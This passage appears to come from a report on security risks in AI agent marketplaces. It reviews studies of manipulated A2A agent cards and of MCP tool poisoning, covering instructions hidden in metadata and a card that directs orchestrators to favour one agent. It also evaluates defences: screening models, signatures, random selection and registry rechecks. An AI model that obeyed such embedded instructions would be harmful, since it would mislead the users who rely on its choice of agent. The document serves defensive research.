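Guirao Aguilera and colleagues surveyed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 valid agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Two reviewers labelled the cards independently, then discussed the ten they disagreed on. They judged 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis agent and contained an instruction for orchestrators to recommend that agent first.

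Both reviewers had called that card malicious from the start. They agreed less about which cards were suspicious. At least one reviewer initially gave 32 cards that label, but both gave it to only 22. The line between marketing and manipulation is a matter of judgement, so the suspicious group could easily have been somewhat larger or smaller.

The survey shows that manipulated cards exist in public but are rare so far. If future cards resembled these, the malicious share would probably be below 1.8%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. But future cards may differ, because manipulation can win little work while there are so few public agents, and the incentive will grow if orchestrators start hiring from the open internet. The survey also couldn't cover agents inside company networks.

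The reviewers judged only the cards' text and did not test the agents. A flight agent with a benign card may still fail half its bookings, and an excellent agent's card may look suspicious only because its marketers wrote an overenthusiastic description.

Evidence is mixed on how common tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's metadata, is among MCP servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP Registry and found no cases, though the scan could recognise only overt ones. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit of 414 internet-facing MCP servers, lists 47 under that heading. The two studies covered different populations and used different methods. Scanners can also raise many false alarms. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, cites a study of MCP security scanners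 in which fewer than half of the sampled alerts survived a manual check.

### Screening by a separate model

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a screening system that checks a card before the orchestrator uses it. After some simpler checks, a separate language model reads the text and labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that misleads it can cause a wrong label but can't take control of the orchestrator. The developer decides whether to reject flagged cards or send them to a person.

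They tested nine screening models on the 310 cards, counting both suspicious and malicious cards as untrusted. The table shows card counts calculated from the published rates for six of the models.

| Screening model | Untrusted cards caught (of 28) | Benign cards wrongly flagged (of 282) | Total flagged | Share of flagged cards that were untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 25 | 92% |
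| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 39 | 64% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 69 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 100 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 | 108 | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 157 | 18% |

GPT-5.5 caught 89.3% of the untrusted cards with a false-alarm rate of 5.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28, but its false-alarm rate was 45.7% and it flagged just over half of all the cards. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Haiku would catch three more untrusted cards but add 115 false alarms. That might be acceptable if the agents handle money and a person reviews every flagged card, but not if the orchestrator rejected flagged agents automatically. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also caught all 28 untrusted cards, with 49 fewer false alarms than Haiku.

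False alarms dominate when manipulation is rare. If a screening model catches a share *r* of untrusted cards and wrongly flags a share *f* of benign ones, and a share *π* of all cards is untrusted, then

$$\text{share of flagged cards that are untrusted} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In the survey, the share of untrusted cards (*π*) was 9%, so 64% of the cards GPT-5.5 flagged would be untrusted. If only 1% of cards were untrusted, that figure would fall to about 15% for GPT-5.5 and about 2% for Haiku.

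The test had only 28 untrusted cards, so Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also made ten manipulated versions of each of 60 benign cards. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. All six commercial models caught at least 97% of the cards with embedded instructions, but their detection rates for exaggerated claims ranged from 52% to 100%. This gap is serious because superlatives alone strongly influenced the models in Wang's experiments.

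Results on one set of cards did not reliably predict results on the other. Mistral Nemo caught 27 of the 28 untrusted cards in the survey but only 34% of the altered ones, and stricter scoring explains only part of the drop. Haiku wrongly flagged 9 of the 60 unaltered cards, compared with the roughly 27 expected from its error rate on the full set of benign cards, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. A developer would therefore need to measure a screening model's errors on the kinds of card the orchestrator receives.

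### Claims that the text cannot settle

A screening model that reads only the text cannot tell that a plausible claim is false. Shi and colleagues found a tool described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but its code placed the order without asking. A text screen would probably treat that description as a sign that the tool was safe.

Their own checker compares descriptions with code. In a sample of 400 tools that people also reviewed, it caught 192 of the 197 inconsistent ones, while Agent Scan, an MCP security scanner, caught 50. The checker's 97% detection rate overstates its performance because half the sample consisted of tools it had already flagged. Reviewers found 5 inconsistent tools among the 200 it had passed. At that rate, it would have missed roughly 380 in the full collection and caught about 83% of the inconsistent tools.

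This method also needs the source code, which A2A providers do not have to reveal. An orchestrator choosing between outside agents would need other evidence for their claims.

### Signed cards and signed claims

A provider signs a card by running its text through a calculation that uses a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result, and the check fails if even one character of the signed text has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text, but the provider can still sign a false claim about refunds.

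Signatures help against an attacker who breaks into an airline's website and replaces its card without obtaining the signing key. For this to work, the orchestrator must require a signature and be able to identify the airline's key. An orchestrator that also accepts unsigned cards, as A2A allows, gets little protection.

Other proposals would have third parties vouch for specific claims. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a scheme in which an accredited body would sign a statement that, for example, an agent complies with US health privacy rules. *InterSAGE* (2026) would require a signed credential for every capability an agent advertises. The value of such a credential depends on what its issuer checked.

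*TessIndex* (2026) proposes that a registry give each agent a sample task and check the output before listing the agent as verified. This would expose agents that cannot do the work at all, but one task is a weak test of reliability. An agent that succeeds half the time would have a 50% chance of passing one test, but only about a 3% chance of passing all of five independent tests.

### Filtering, then choosing at random

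Developers can also limit what a provider gains from a persuasive description. Blankenstein and colleagues have a small model, Qwen3-14B, read the request and list every candidate that can handle it. A program then picks one at random and passes only that one to the main model. Praise in a description then gives the provider no advantage, as long as the small model considers only whether each candidate can do the job.

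The test of the filter used 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate services, of which two to five were suitable. Of the services the filter kept, 99.6% were suitable (precision 0.996), and it kept 88.6% of the suitable services (recall 0.886). It returned exactly the right list for 69% of requests.

When only two services were suitable, the filter dropped one of them in 137 of 300 requests, which defeated its purpose because only one option was left. The shares can still even out if the filter drops different services each time, but if it keeps dropping the same ones, it only moves the bias to an earlier step.

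The remedy nevertheless reduced bias considerably in a test with GPT-4.1 mini.

| Distance from equal shares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Between services | 0.338 | 0.108 |
| Between list positions | 0.422 | 0.079 |
| Average | 0.380 | 0.094 |

Even a random choice would score about 0.04 over 500 requests, because chance makes the shares slightly uneven. Some of the remaining bias came from a weather service that still received fewer calls than the others. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest that the model may have had trouble using this service even when it was the only one available.

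Equal shares are a sensible goal only when the candidates are equally good. In the earlier example with three unequal flight agents, choosing at random succeeds on 70% of bookings, while always choosing the best agent succeeds on 90%. The filter's high precision doesn't help here, because all three agents can book flights.

A developer with performance records could also have the filter drop clearly worse candidates. Removing the weakest flight agent would raise the success rate to 80%. If no records exist yet, random choice also gives every candidate some work, so the developer can start collecting results.

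### Shuffling the list

Randomising the order of the candidates before each request is simpler and needs no second model. It prevents any provider from always benefiting from a favourable position, but Blankenstein and colleagues point out that it does not remove a preference for a particular provider. They rotated every list in their experiment, and the distances between services were still 0.25 to 0.37.

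Shuffling the order of the agents spreads the benefit of a favoured position among the providers, but the model still favours that position. Suppose two flight agents have identical listings but succeed on 90% and 50% of bookings, and a model picks whichever comes first 86% of the time, as Wang's results imply for two small GPT-5.4 models. With shuffling, the model would pick each agent about half the time, despite the difference in their success rates.

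| Order of the list | Expected success |
|---|---|
| Better agent always first | 84% |
| Shuffled for each request | 70% |
| Worse agent always first | 56% |

Shuffling is therefore a good precaution when the developer doesn't know which agent is better. A developer who does know could list the better one first, but would have to test the model beforehand. Some models, like Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Wang's exploratory trials, seldom choose the first of two neutral listings.

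### Standard formats

A2A and MCP both prescribe the fields of a listing, so software can reject incomplete ones. However, a valid format is weak evidence of competence. Afsar randomly sampled 400 entries from the MCP Registry for servers that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, a large library of software packages, and tried to start each server once, without repairs or login details.

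195 servers, or 48.8%, started and responded correctly, while 150 failed to start, 53 needed login details and 2 were unavailable. Some of the failed servers might have started on a second attempt. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, and none had a serious error in its parameter schema, so checking for such errors wouldn't help an orchestrator choose between these tools.

Providers also leave optional fields empty. MCP lets them indicate whether a tool only reads data or can also delete it, but 58.8% of the tools in Afsar's sample had no such labels. Providers might also leave an optional field for test results empty.

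Standard formats could reduce the influence of wording in other ways, although the evidence is indirect. In the email experiment by Li and colleagues, models avoided a tool because its recipient field had an unusual name. If tools for the same task used the same field names, that difference would disappear. Tight length limits on free text would leave less room for praise. The MCP Registry already limits its descriptions to 100 characters, according to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026). But that limit applies to descriptions of whole servers, not to the longer tool descriptions that a model reads, which come from the servers themselves.

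### What registries check

A vetted registry could do some of this checking once for everyone, but the official MCP Registry does little of it. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that publishers must prove they control the web domain or GitHub account in a server's name. The registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to the marketplaces that reuse its entries. Those marketplaces may also add ratings or select servers for quality.

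Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work, but keep low-quality servers and those with security flaws. A description full of marketing counts as spam if the software does something unrelated, but a working tool with a boastful description can stay. Afsar's results suggest that many broken servers also remain in the registry.

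A2A doesn't prescribe a way to find agents, so organisations that run registries of agent cards can set their own entry rules. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes registries that verify providers' statements, convert them to a standard form and record the evidence in a public log.

There is only weak evidence that selecting servers by hand improves quality. Afsar got 16 of 24 well-known MCP servers to start (66.7%), compared with 48.8% in the random sample. With so few servers, the difference could be due to chance. Popularity is not a good substitute for vetting, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of security problems the scan detected.

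### Listings that change after a check

A registry's approval can go out of date. Kraishan found that 51.1% of the servers with more than one published version had changed their listing between versions. Kraishan also found 370 servers that had kept their name but moved to a different internet host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

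Bharti followed the registry for 89 days and found that about 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often in the past caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description as soon as its text changes, along with regular checks of the whole registry.

The workload would be manageable with a good screening model. Bharti counted about 39 changed descriptions a day, and Afsar found the registry growing by about 195 servers a day. If nearly all of these were benign and the models made errors at the same rates as they did on agent cards, GPT-5.5 would raise about 12 false alarms a day and Haiku about 105.

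Even this would not cover tool descriptions, the text that matters most for delegation. Kraishan found that the registry stores no tool definitions, so a provider can rewrite a tool's description without changing anything in the registry. Kraishan recommends that the registry record each version of these definitions and require users' consent again when a server moves to a new host. Until then, a user's software can save the host and package it first accepted and warn the user if either changes. If it also saved the tool descriptions, it could screen them again whenever the server sent different text.
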